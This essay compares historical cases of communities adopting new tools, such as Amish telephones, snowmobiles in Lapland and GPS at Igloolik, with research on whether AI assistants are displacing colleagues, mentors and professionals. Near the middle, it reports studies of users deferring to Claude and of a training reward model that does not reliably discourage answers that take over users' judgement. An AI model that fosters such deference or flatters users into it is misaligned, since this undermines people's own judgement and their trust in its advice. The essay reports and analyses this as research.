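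Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then collectively disconnected them in 1910 after gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels. Phones were still useful, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2011) describes a Maryland dairy farmer who shared a landline with two other families, two minutes' walk from his house. He could make calls when he needed to without the phone interrupting his dinner.

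Mobile phones were harder to keep at the end of a lane. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work each day and needed to make calls. Several ministers feared private text messages and pornography. The settlement developed a "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or reach the internet, the rest of the crew can hear every call, and it is deliberately awkward to carry.

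Districts can enforce such decisions because members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung and may be excommunicated if they break that promise, according to Elizabethtown College. Neighbours also know one another well enough to notice a new telephone. Refusing a tool is also less dangerous for the Amish than it was for Māori communities, which could lose their land if they had no muskets. An Amish carpenter without a mobile phone may lose a customer, but he can hire a driver or ask a neighbour to make a call, because the people around him own cars and phones.

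Refusing a tool still has drawbacks. Some Amish shops advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, because that is when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. A magazine article reposted in Humanist's *thoughtful deliberations on technology* reports that a fifth of the membership left to form their own church, mainly because of a disagreement about the telephone. It dates the split to the 1920s, at least ten years after the Lancaster households had disconnected their phones. Ems, who thinks others could learn from the Amish, points out that children get relatively little formal education and that shunning can be devastating for people the church has expelled. The review also gives the bishop some influence over telephones that he wouldn't have if each household decided for itself.

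Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it, and she interprets this as room to adapt, not hypocrisy. But an Amish businessman who spoke to young people in Lancaster County in 2014 argued that people can't consistently make good choices alone, and that a phone with internet access makes their choices private, so the community has no chance to advise them. Nolt found districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had given up mobile phones for a bulkier wireless telephone that could only be used for calls.

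Communities are now responding differently to AI too. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (ponder) reports that some Amish groups in Ohio have enthusiastically taken up ChatGPT, while *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that rabbis of the strictly Orthodox Haredi community regard AI as a threat to the entire social fabric.

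## How early could the changes be seen?

An Amish church that reviews its rules twice a year can reverse a decision about a tool if members notice the tool's effects in time. In most of the other recorded cases, somebody noticed fairly early that people were treating one another differently. Observers were much worse at predicting which of these changes would last.

### Five chronologies

| Case | Tool arrives | First recorded remark | First published diagnosis | Later verdict |
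|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel axes, Yir Yoront | Probably before the reserve existed (early 1900s) | 1934: Sharp notes fewer increase ceremonies | 1952, after a prediction in his 1937 thesis | 1984: Taylor finds that the beliefs have lasted |
| Muskets, Māori | By 1807 | After 1814: rival leaders complain about Hongi's monopoly | Early European accounts, some with inflated death tolls | 2003: Ballara cuts the death tolls; historians still dispute the causes |
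| Snowmobiles, northern Finland | Late 1961 | 1968: Pelto and two colleagues call it a "revolution" | 1971: Müller-Wille and Pelto warn of a growing gap in wealth | 2018: Itkonen reports far fewer herders and also blames the state |
| GPS, Igloolik | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s: people worry that young hunters rely on machines | 2005: Aporta and Higgs | Wider effect on elders' standing unmeasured |
| Mobile phones, Russian tundra | 2001–05 | Mid-2000s: visitors have less news to bring | 2009: Stammler | 2021: Yaptik finds drivers still carrying news between camps |

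We can't tell from these dates how long a change took to become visible. Sharp made his first remark in 1934 because he had arrived in 1933. If steel came before the mission, people may have quarrelled over borrowed axes for thirty years before an anthropologist was there to record it.

Igloolik was better prepared, because people there were already recording what elders knew when the first GPS receivers appeared. An elders' society and the local research centre had run an oral history project since 1986. Aporta (2003) drew on it in *Old Routes, New Trails*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of his article with Higgs.

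Researchers usually published their diagnoses too late to affect whether people adopted the tool. When Sharp's article came out in 1952, nearly all the bush people he described had been living in mission villages for ten years. Utsjoki's last sled driver had bought his snowmobile more than four years before Müller-Wille and Pelto published their warning.

That warning was cautious and has proved fairly accurate. They wrote that there "may be" a widening gulf between "haves" and "have nots", and that herding was changing from most people's livelihood into the occupation of a small professional group. Far fewer Skolts were herding by 2002, although subsidies had also helped to push out small owners.

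At the time, however, the signs were mixed. Müller-Wille and Pelto also saw Sámi from different areas meeting more often, now that they could travel faster, and feeling more solidarity. The winter of 1967–68 was so harsh that several hundred reindeer starved in the Kaldoaivi district. A herder who was struggling when Müller-Wille arrived that year might have been suffering from the weather rather than the price of a snowmobile.

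### When an elder asks a younger man

The most striking early sign is a reversal in who asks whom. Sharp noticed this among the Yir Yoront while it was happening, but the reversal did not last at Edward River.

Aporta recorded a milder reversal at Igloolik. An elder, Lukie Airut, was leading a hunting party back to a cabin in a blizzard. He knew that Iyerak, a hunter in his late forties, had saved the cabin's position on a GPS receiver. Airut found his own way to the lake where the cabin stood, and only then asked Iyerak to take them to the door. Iyerak thought that without the receiver they would have guessed and followed the shore.

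On another occasion, an elder took the lead back. Louis Alianakuluk had joined a search for an overdue traveller, again in a blizzard, and the leader was following his GPS in a straight line. Alianakuluk realised they were heading for a field of pressure ridges, where colliding ice piles up, and possibly for the open water beyond. He caught up with the leader, told him they had to go round, and took over, steering by snow banks that the prevailing wind had built. They reached their destination.

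Airut chose when to use the receiver, and Alianakuluk decided when to stop trusting it. An observer who noted only that an elder had asked a younger man for directions would have missed how much authority the elder still had. An old Yir Yoront man who needed his wife's axe had less choice about whether to ask. But both GPS stories come from trips that included an elder, so they can't show how many young hunters had begun to travel without one.

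### Gatherings that shrink

Sharp remarked in 1934 that people were holding fewer increase ceremonies, the yearly rites by which they tried to keep up the supply of plants and animals they ate. He wondered whether merely knowing about European food had shaken their faith in the rites. They had come to value this food so highly that they imagined the homes of the dead overflowing with tea, sugar, flour and beef.

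He was right that the ceremonies were in trouble, since people had given them up by the time of Taylor's fieldwork. They had come to believe the bush had plenty of game without the help of ritual, but they still believed in the powers the rites had addressed. Falling attendance was therefore a sign that the ceremonies would end, but not that people would lose the beliefs behind them.

The loss of some gatherings is harder to notice because nobody thinks of them as gatherings. At Igloolik, boys used to learn the land while travelling by dog team, which was slow and quiet enough for conversation. Snowmobiles made it impossible to talk on the move, so older hunters taught during tea breaks, at camps and in pauses after a hunt, when they would ask a boy where a place was. Aporta described this change in hindsight, more than thirty years after snowmobiles began to replace dogs in the Canadian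 Arctic. The lessons continued, probably with less time for them, but nobody had measured how much boys learned either while travelling or during stops.

### The young as experts

Observers nearly always notice when young people understand a new tool better than their elders do. Young people had this advantage with snowmobiles in Finland and with phones on the Russian tundra, where young men taught their fathers' generation. The advantage has been a weak predictor of later changes in authority, because a father can learn about a phone from his son and still expect him to obey.

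The advantage may also be short-lived. In 1998 about forty hunters at Igloolik owned GPS receivers, and perhaps twenty to thirty were using them or learning how. Some had received theirs free with an all-terrain vehicle. These early models required some knowledge of map coordinates, which favoured people who had been to school. Older Inuit who had grown up on the land and spoke only Inuktitut generally did not use them.

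In May 2000 the United States stopped adding deliberate errors to GPS signals, and the local hunters' association began selling a new receiver at an ordinary shop price. Receivers soon displayed maps. One hunter in his early thirties had hardly used his old receiver, but on the new one he could recognise the shape of the land and ignore the numbers. Someone who had become known in 1998 for understanding coordinates would have had much less to teach a few years later.

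Youth was also a poor guide to who used the receivers well. Several users Aporta quotes were experienced men in their forties. George Qulaut, in his late forties, at first said he would never try one because he wanted to use traditional knowledge. He changed his mind after a walrus hunt in thick fog. His brother-in-law's receiver pointed straight at Igloolik, and his uncle Satuqsi, an elder, agreed with the direction but insisted on following the coast because he expected ice in the way. Qulaut concluded that the receiver and his uncle had both been right, and he became "attached" to GPS while still knowing when to doubt it.

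### When outsiders begin to settle matters

Where people began taking decisions or quarrels to the outsiders who supplied the goods, the change usually lasted. Sharp noticed in the 1930s that white people at the mission had become a new kind of boss. Forty years later, managers were still making most public decisions at Edward River. Among the Siane, leaders asked Europeans to arbitrate a war in late 1944, and regular government patrols soon followed.

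The Māori leaders who complained to the missionary Samuel Marsden about Hongi's monopoly on guns were worried about a rival chief. That monopoly weakened within years as guns spread. In hindsight, taking the complaint to a foreigner was at least as important as the monopoly, since the British later claimed the right to govern them all.

This sign seems slightly better at predicting outside rule than it is, though. An outsider who settles disputes already exercises some authority, so the sign often shows that outside rule has begun. The outsiders in these cases also had governments behind them. The company that makes a GPS receiver can change how it works, but Aporta does not describe anyone at Igloolik asking the company to settle a quarrel.

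Officials at Edward River could have seen how dependent residents and managers were becoming on each other, but according to Taylor, the government department in charge judged its success in its annual reports almost entirely by the building projects it had finished. The department had no formal way to collect information about how people there got on, and its staff kept leaving. Few nurses stayed longer than two years between 1968 and 1975. A visitor who saw the new houses, school and store might well have thought the place was becoming an ordinary country town.

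### False alarms

Some early changes do not last. When snowmobiles first came to Utsjoki, herders stopped using dogs to help move reindeer into the corral. A researcher who visited that winter could have reported, with good evidence, that herders had given up herding dogs for good. After some experience with the machines, the herders brought the dogs back.

Sharp's forecast is the most famous false alarm. He had seen real anxiety, fights over tobacco, and men breaking their society's rules. Taylor later called this a "short-run perturbation", which ended once people had a steadier supply of European goods. For several years, a society about to break down may look much like one that is adjusting to something new.

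For this reason, a sign that appears in every disruptive case may still predict disruption poorly. Suppose that 200 villages receive a new tool, and older people lose much of their authority in 20 of them. In all 20, the young become the experts first. But the young also become the experts in 90 of the 180 villages where older people keep their authority. Older people therefore lose authority in 20 of the 110 villages with the sign, or 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all villages. The sign nearly doubles the estimated risk, but more than four in five warnings based on it would be false.

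By comparison, outsiders might settle quarrels in only 12 of the 20 disrupted villages and 6 of the other 180. Someone who relied on this sign would miss eight of the villages where older people lose authority. But 12 of the 18 villages where it appears would be disrupted, so an alarm would be right two times in three.

The sign that looks less reliable gives better warnings because it rarely appears where nothing is wrong. The absence of young experts is a more useful sign than their presence, since none of the 90 villages without them is disrupted. To do this calculation for a real tool, researchers would need to know how often each sign appears in harmless cases, which they seldom write up.

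### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he argued a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when people know too little about its harm to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

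Even people who look carefully can miss a technology's effects early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that young technologies are still changing, and that many effects appear only after people use them widely and build other arrangements around them. Those arrangements then make the technology hard to give up.

The snowmobile followed this course in about five years. In the winter of 1962–63, only a few herders in Kaldoaivi were trying out snowmobiles, and they could still have sold the machines. But with so few in use, nobody could have seen how petrol bills would affect small owners once everybody had to keep up. By 1967 the herders no longer needed their trained draught reindeer and had sold them to other parts of Lapland for racing. To go back to sleds, they would have had to train new animals and find a way to compete with neighbours who kept their snowmobiles.

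Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct, rather than try to predict better. They could do this mainly by keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The Yamal herders who kept their sledge reindeer had such an option, whether or not they saw it that way, and it served them well when Soviet transport collapsed. Collingridge also thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even before they knew much about the new technology. The older cases can help in this way, but how much they help depends on how similar they are.

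After several fatal and near-fatal accidents, Igloolik's research centre began to offer GPS courses in Inuktitut, hoping that young people's fascination with the device would lead them to learn the older ways of navigating too. More people used GPS afterwards, and Aporta reports some evidence of new interest in Inuit wayfinding. Nobody formally evaluated the courses, so it is unclear whether their students could find their way home without GPS.

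The dilemma fits recipient societies less well in one respect, because it presupposes that people have early control. Genus and Stirling say that the notion of control itself can be as much a problem as a help, and they criticise much of the later work on responsible innovation for paying too little attention to power. A community that receives a finished tool from abroad can only refuse it, limit it or teach people to use it carefully.

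The people affected sometimes knew what was changing. In March 2001, less than a year after the satellite signals had improved, Aporta presented some of his results to Igloolik's elders, and they began to discuss GPS without being asked. They all admired it, but they worried that receivers break, that young people would stop learning what earlier generations had taught, and that an inexperienced hunter might follow a straight line onto thin ice. Hunters could already pick out GPS users' snowmobile tracks because they were straighter than the old trails. The elders could warn young hunters about the ice, but they had no say in how the receivers worked.

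## Are people turning to AI assistants instead of to one another?

Igloolik's elders had watched GPS receivers spread for several years before they discussed them with Aporta in 2001. AI assistants have spread much faster. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users. In the United States, 30 per cent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a week, according to a 2026 Gallup figure cited in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

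People can use AI assistants heavily without asking one another less, because they may ask an assistant things they would never have asked anybody or would have typed into a search engine. Some researchers have therefore looked at help-seeking, which means asking a person or a machine for information, advice or practical help. Much of this work covers programmers, office workers and computing students, who may have changed more than other people because they took up AI early and ask many questions that a machine can answer well.

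### Fewer questions from junior engineers

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of those, and analysed 200,000 records of work with its coding tool (Anthropic, 2025). On average, employees said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier.

Interviewees often said they now went first to Claude with questions they used to take to colleagues. One asked far more questions than before but sent 80 to 90 per cent of them to Claude. This employee's colleagues may be getting about as many questions as before, or far fewer. If the employee used to ask ten questions a week and now asks fifty, with 80 per cent going to Claude, colleagues still get ten. If the total rose only to twenty, with 90 per cent going to Claude, they get two. Anthropic doesn't report how many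 questions the employee asked, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Another employee relied on the team 80 per cent less but called the remaining 20 per cent crucial and still talked to people about it. After hunters in Igloolik got GPS receivers, they still needed elders' advice about the ice.

One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Another, who had learned to program "the hard way", was less sure that AI helps beginners and thought a junior would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Neither view is based on a test of what the juniors had learned.

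Experienced people still had something to teach. A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of thing a talented junior might suggest. It took experience to see the danger, but a junior who is satisfied with Claude's answer may never show it to anyone more experienced.

About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their teams had not changed. Where it had, people sometimes needed specialists less, as well as senior colleagues. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface with Claude, which surprised the designers. Another engineer said that, with AI, a couple of weeks of building and meetings could become a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues there to comment, which gave them a new reason to meet.

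The employees worked for the company that sells Claude and did not answer anonymously, which gave them some reason to praise it. Their complaints about losing contact with colleagues are therefore probably more credible than their enthusiasm. Sixty-eight of them responded to open invitations and 64 to direct messages sent to 207 people, and the researchers interviewed the first 53 who replied. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to come forward. Claude has also become far more capable since then, so employees may well need a colleague for a smaller share of their questions now.

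### An experiment on asking a colleague

Interviews can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in an office. Chow and colleagues tried to isolate it by asking 248 American office workers to imagine a series of situations. All of them used AI at work at least a few times a week, and none strongly distrusted it. In each scenario, they were preparing a presentation due the same day and had just sought reassurance about their view of something, brainstormed ideas, checked a draft or looked up information.

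Each participant read ten scenarios, eight in which they had used AI and two in which they had not. After each one they rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would value, seek and use feedback from a particular colleague. Their average rating was 0.24 points lower in the scenarios where they had used AI. The average would fall by about that much if one person in four lowered their answer by one point and everyone else stayed the same. Participants still leaned towards asking for feedback, with average ratings for the four tasks ranging from 3.62 to 3.97, above the midpoint of 3.

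AI made the most difference to brainstorming, where it lowered the rating by 0.41 points. One participant expected AI's ideas to be "much more reliable and better sourced than my coworkers". The rating fell by 0.26 for checking a draft. The drops for reassurance (0.17) and looking things up (0.12) were small enough to be chance. AI is good at looking things up, but people were already the least inclined to bother a colleague about that, so the rating had less room to fall than it did for brainstorming.

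Whether colleagues could see the conversation mattered much more than whether AI had helped with the task or done all of it, or whether it had access to the company's own documents. Neither of those made a detectable difference. Participants' ratings were 0.31 points lower when they had used AI privately than when they had used it in a shared workspace. The scenarios with AI were split about evenly between the two, so private use seems to have lowered ratings by roughly 0.4 points and visible use by only about 0.1.

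Participants said that a colleague who could see their conversation with the AI would not need the whole problem explained and would know they had already tried to solve it. The Amish businessman who worried about private use of phones had a similar concern. But Chow and colleagues point out that in a shared workspace, a worker could add a colleague to a long exchange with AI and leave them to work out what the question is.

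The experiment is good evidence that imagining AI use makes people slightly less inclined to ask a colleague. It is weaker evidence about behavior in offices, because participants only said what they would do and saw no answer from an AI. A real answer, good or bad, would presumably affect what they did next. The colleague in the scenarios was also a peer with similar experience, so the results are more relevant to cooperation than to authority. They can't show whether a new employee would consult the head of the department less.

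Chow and colleagues suggest that junior workers' relationships are more vulnerable than managers', because juniors' ratings were about half a point lower in the scenarios with AI. But only 21 participants were managers, and the comparison left out the scenarios without AI, so managers may simply be more willing to ask for help, with or without AI.

The same paper cites other research linking frequent use of AI at work to loneliness, but also to a stronger desire for company and more help given to colleagues. People who miss contact at work may seek it out, so a drop in questions to colleagues could partly correct itself.

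### No matching drop in meetings

Field experiments have the advantage of recording what people do. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyses one with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Microsoft ran it to see how work changed when people had Copilot, its assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs.

Workers used Copilot most often to summarise meetings. They could have skipped some meetings and read the summaries instead, but Dillon and colleagues found no matching reduction in meeting time. They suggest that summaries made meetings more useful, so workers moved other tasks, such as brainstorming, into them. That would be the opposite of what office workers said they would do in the experiment with imagined scenarios. But this explanation is a guess, as nobody recorded what people talked about in the meetings.

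Time in meetings is also a rough measure of help-seeking, because an employee can attend as many meetings as before and still stop going to colleagues' desks with questions.

Another problem is that the comparison group may also have access to AI assistants. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Stanton, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment that gave Copilot to half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The other half could still use ChatGPT, which had been available for nearly a year when the experiment began. An experiment like this measures the effect of getting a more convenient assistant. If both groups had already begun asking colleagues less because of ChatGPT, comparing them would not reveal it.

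### Students who pass on ChatGPT's answers

Computing students have long relied on one another for help with difficult assignments. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 of them at seven North American universities between June and October 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Thirteen said that help they asked for or gave now went through AI.

One student had never used AI herself, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another student put her classmates' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers. They thanked her warmly, although, as she said, "I did nothing."

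Her classmates were still coming to her, so she kept some of her standing as a helper, at least until they noticed where the answers came from. A Kerala auctioneer who phoned other markets also passed on information from elsewhere, but he could judge it and had lent the boat owner money. A student who only relays ChatGPT's answers is easy to bypass, and some students were already telling others to go straight to ChatGPT. One said that if you admit you are struggling, someone will probably tell you to "just ChatGPT that instead".

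Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their wider community, such as greater isolation. Group chats where students used to discuss homework had gone quiet. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society said that beginners had much less to do with experienced students. This is the remark in the study most relevant to authority, because experienced students know things that newcomers don't think to ask about, such as which opportunities to apply for.

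Students also explained why they preferred AI. Asking a person means judging their mood and whether they are in a hurry, but "with ChatGPT, you don't have to be polite", one said. Another said that AI saved him whole evenings of being stuck. Without being asked about it, seven students brought up shame about using AI. Some feared that others would think them lazy or stupid.

Hou and colleagues rightly call the changes anecdotal. The interviewers asked students directly whether AI had affected their community, which may have encouraged them to blame it for things they had not previously connected with it. Only the older students had spent much time at university before ChatGPT existed, so a first-year who found the group chat quiet couldn't know from experience whether it had ever been busy.

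A larger survey gave less cause for concern. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 computing students at 23 Dutch high schools, colleges and universities. Students ranked where they went for help in a particular course. High school students put friends and classmates first, and older students put online search first. AI came behind both friends and online search.

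European university students had answered the same question in an earlier survey, run three times during 2023–24, when AI was rising in the rankings. By spring 2025, AI's rank among university students had hardly changed since the last of those rounds. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues concluded that its rise as a source of help seemed to have stabilised, and they found no clear evidence that students were helping one another less.

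However, friends can still rank first even if students turn to them much less than before. A student who used to ask friends ten questions a week and AI two might now ask friends four and AI three. "Online search" is also less distinct from AI now that some search engines include AI tools. And a student who ranks friends first may be getting ChatGPT's answers from them, as the American student who never used AI did.

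Both studies may therefore be right. Dutch students could still turn to friends but get a different kind of help from them. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues suggest other explanations, including more competition or heavier exposure to AI in North America, and they recommend repeating the interviews in Europe.

The survey also asked whether AI can guide students as effectively as a human teacher. About 41 per cent of the high school students agreed, compared with 37 per cent at universities and 33 per cent at colleges. About 41 per cent of high school students also trusted what AI produced, more than twice the share among college and university students. The high school students may become more sceptical once they know more about programming and can catch AI's mistakes. If they don't, later groups of university students will arrive with more faith in AI than their predecessors had.

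### Quiet office hours and paper exams

Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed 13 computer science instructors at nine American universities and colleges. Six said that fewer students came to office hours, when students can drop in with questions. One of the six also said that students were posting fewer questions online, and that more of those who did come to office hours brought code they could not explain.

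Some of these students may have stayed away because AI had already answered their questions. Another instructor suggested that others stayed away because AI had done their homework, so they could not explain what had gone wrong with it and didn't know what to ask. The researchers add that students may fear revealing their AI use in a conversation with an instructor. If so, AI can lead students to ask instructors fewer questions even when it has not given them useful answers.

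One instructor thought students had become more solitary. The instructor even missed the old way of cheating, because it at least required friends. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructor could not know AI was the cause. None of the reports about office hours included attendance records. We also can't tell how common the change is from thirteen instructors, some of whom recruited others.

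Instructors have authority as advisers, whom students consult because they think the instructors know more, and as examiners, who can fail them. By these accounts, students were seeking advice from instructors less, while instructors were becoming stricter examiners. Nine of the 13 instructors had adopted some form of paper exam. One course now fails anybody who scores below 50 per cent on the exams combined, whatever their homework marks. Another allows only programming features that the class has covered, and about half the students lost marks on the first assignment.

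Many instructors disliked this new work. One had time to submit only a quarter of the suspected cases to the university's disciplinary office. Another got better results by showing students in class how to make AI ask them questions instead of giving answers, and by telling them that using AI was not the problem. The students then became much more willing to admit to using it. This instructor still set paper exams, but also kept a role in how students used AI.

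Researchers have paid less attention to how AI affects students' relationships than to how it affects their learning. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 224 papers that discussed harms of AI in university computing courses. Harms to thinking and knowledge were the most common subject and had the most evidence. Far fewer papers discussed social harms, and many papers across the collection described harms without measuring them. The shortage of evidence about students' relationships may mean that those relationships have changed little, or that few researchers have studied them.

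### Treating the assistant as a superior

People can also treat the AI assistant itself as an authority figure that offers superior or definitive guidance, which Sharma and colleagues call authority projection. In the stronger cases, users seek the assistant's permission or verdict before they act. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models screen the conversations, rate them and summarise groups of similar ones.

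Anthropic published the rates separately in a summary of the study:

| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes as an expert on one subject | 1 in 175 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than the user | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a ruler or god to whom the user submits | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild cases are hard to object to. A user who calls Claude the expert on tax forms may be right, and Sharma and colleagues note that people commonly and appropriately treat doctors as authorities.

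In the severe cases, users called Claude "Master", asked permission to do ordinary things, and deferred to it about money and relationships. In Weber's terms, this would be authority without force, since Claude cannot punish a user who ignores it. Severe cases were about twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd because each step on the scale should be harder to reach than the last.

This is probably partly because some users were playing. The summaries of severe cases mention role-play, as well as comments in computer code such as "Problem solved, my master". The rating model also made mistakes. In the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by role, Claude was most often an expert, mentor or adviser. The second most common role was a servant who had to call the user "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. The figure of 1 in 3,900 is therefore probably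 an overestimate of the share of people who seriously submit to Claude.

The researchers checked the ratings against human judgements, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test, because there are only four levels, including "none". A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating in all but the severe cases.

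Far more users asked Claude for verdicts on their private lives without giving it a grand title. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or what to write to an ex. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead someone to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. They found at least moderate potential for this in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

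People also take these questions to friends, parents, clergy and doctors. Most of the 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude came from people who had some human support, and in about a quarter that support had collapsed. Some of the most dependent users said that their families would not help or that years of therapy had not worked. For people with nobody to turn to, Claude may have filled an existing gap.

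The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user had once taken the same question to a doctor or a parent, or still did. To find out, someone would have to follow the same people for months or years and record whom they asked. The studies of offices and classrooms did not track patients, families or congregations this way either.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm became more common, particularly after May 2025. So did conditions that the researchers thought might make harm more likely. The main trend combines four of these conditions: authority projection, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. Vulnerability rose substantially, so the combined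 rise need not mean that more users were treating Claude as a superior.

Even the combined rise may partly reflect who chose to give feedback. As Claude improved, fewer people had reason to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in it.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm. Their ratings were below average when they had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it. Companies use people's preferences to train assistants, so firm verdicts could become more common because users like them at the time. The researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement. The scoring model did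 not strongly favour these answers, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

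## Which social structures could AI assistants dissolve?

People can stop asking someone questions and still accept that person's authority. Kerala's auctioneers kept their authority after phones arrived because they also lent fishers money, and elders at Igloolik kept theirs because they still knew which ice was safe. To guess how AI assistants will affect mentors, doctors or priests, we need to know what others get from these people besides answers, whether juniors can use an assistant without going through their seniors, and whether law or custom will keep people asking when they no longer need the answer.

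Nobody has yet seen AI assistants dissolve any of these structures. The forecasts below assume that assistants keep improving and stay cheap. If a good assistant cost as much to run as a snowmobile, it would probably favour people who were already well off.

### Apprentices and mentors

A mentor's authority rests on practical skill, and often on a say in who gets promoted. Juniors usually do dull work for low wages in exchange for what they learn. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that a master in effect offers to train someone who will then work for a while for less than the value of what they produce. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the modern example of a law firm, which can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's review of contracts and so cover the cost of training before a rival firm can hire the lawyer away.

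AI assistants can also review contracts, which gives seniors less reason to employ juniors. Since juniors also have less reason to ask seniors for help, AI assistants threaten mentoring. By contrast, Yir Yoront elders lost some of their borrowers when steel axes arrived, but the axes gave them no reason to do without sons.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) calculates when firms would still profit from training juniors. If a fully trained worker produces more than about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*) times as much as AI alone, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces work worth $300 an hour and AI produces work worth $100. The ratio is three, so training is still at least as profitable as before. If AI improves to $150 and the lawyer doesn't, the ratio falls to two. The firm then has less knowledge left that a junior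 would accept low wages to learn. Training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

Payroll records suggest that firms already want fewer juniors. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites records in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, so a general slump there is a less likely explanation, though firms in trouble often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The records also can't show how the juniors who did get jobs treat their seniors.

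Senior software engineers interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) said that AI had taken over the simple tasks that juniors used to learn from. Nobody had designed those tasks as training. One engineer recalled doing "development grunt work" without complaint and teaching himself the rest. When training is only a by-product of other activity, it can disappear without anyone deciding to end it, as happened to the conversations Inuit boys had with older hunters on dog sleds.

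AI may also make apprentices more useful. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, it raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points, and they understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards. The experiment didn't measure what they would know after years of working this way. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) reports on a smaller Canadian study in which 26 young professionals logged their AI use for a week. AI generally accounted for only a small part of their daily tasks, and its effects varied with the workplace.

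Mentoring will probably weaken most in office jobs where most of the knowledge is written down, and least where learners must handle pipes, patients or machinery. Researchers could check this by recording how many hours juniors and seniors spend on the same tasks in firms that adopted AI at different times. Mentoring would be weakening if those hours fell and juniors made more serious mistakes once in charge. It would be holding if firms began to pay for the training they used to provide in exchange for juniors' cheap work.

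### Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals

Doctors have knowledge that few other people have, but they also have the legal power to prescribe. An AI assistant can explain a scan or draft a will, but in most places it can't sign a prescription or represent someone in court. No professional body can strike it off for a mistake.

Licensed professionals are therefore likely to lose authority as advisers before they lose their position as gatekeepers. A patient who has already chosen a drug with an assistant's help may visit the doctor only for a signature. This change would not show up in appointment figures, just as the survival of the old beliefs did not show up in the parish register at Edward River. A better measure would be what patients do when the doctor and the assistant disagree. If they mostly follow the doctor, she still has authority, even if they asked the assistant first.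 Doctors have lost much of that authority, though not their legal power, if patients go from one to another until somebody signs.

Professions may also use AI to protect themselves. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi expect established businesses to use new technology "to deepen moats rather than drain them". For example, lawyers might persuade legislators that a lawyer must check every contract an assistant writes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that laws written with AI's help could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI. Both could happen, in which case clients would need an assistant to deal with the law and would still be legally required to hire a lawyer.

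*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) goes much further, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". It argues that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. This seems too strong for the licensed professions, because a legislature can keep requiring a licence long after the public has stopped believing in the expertise behind it.

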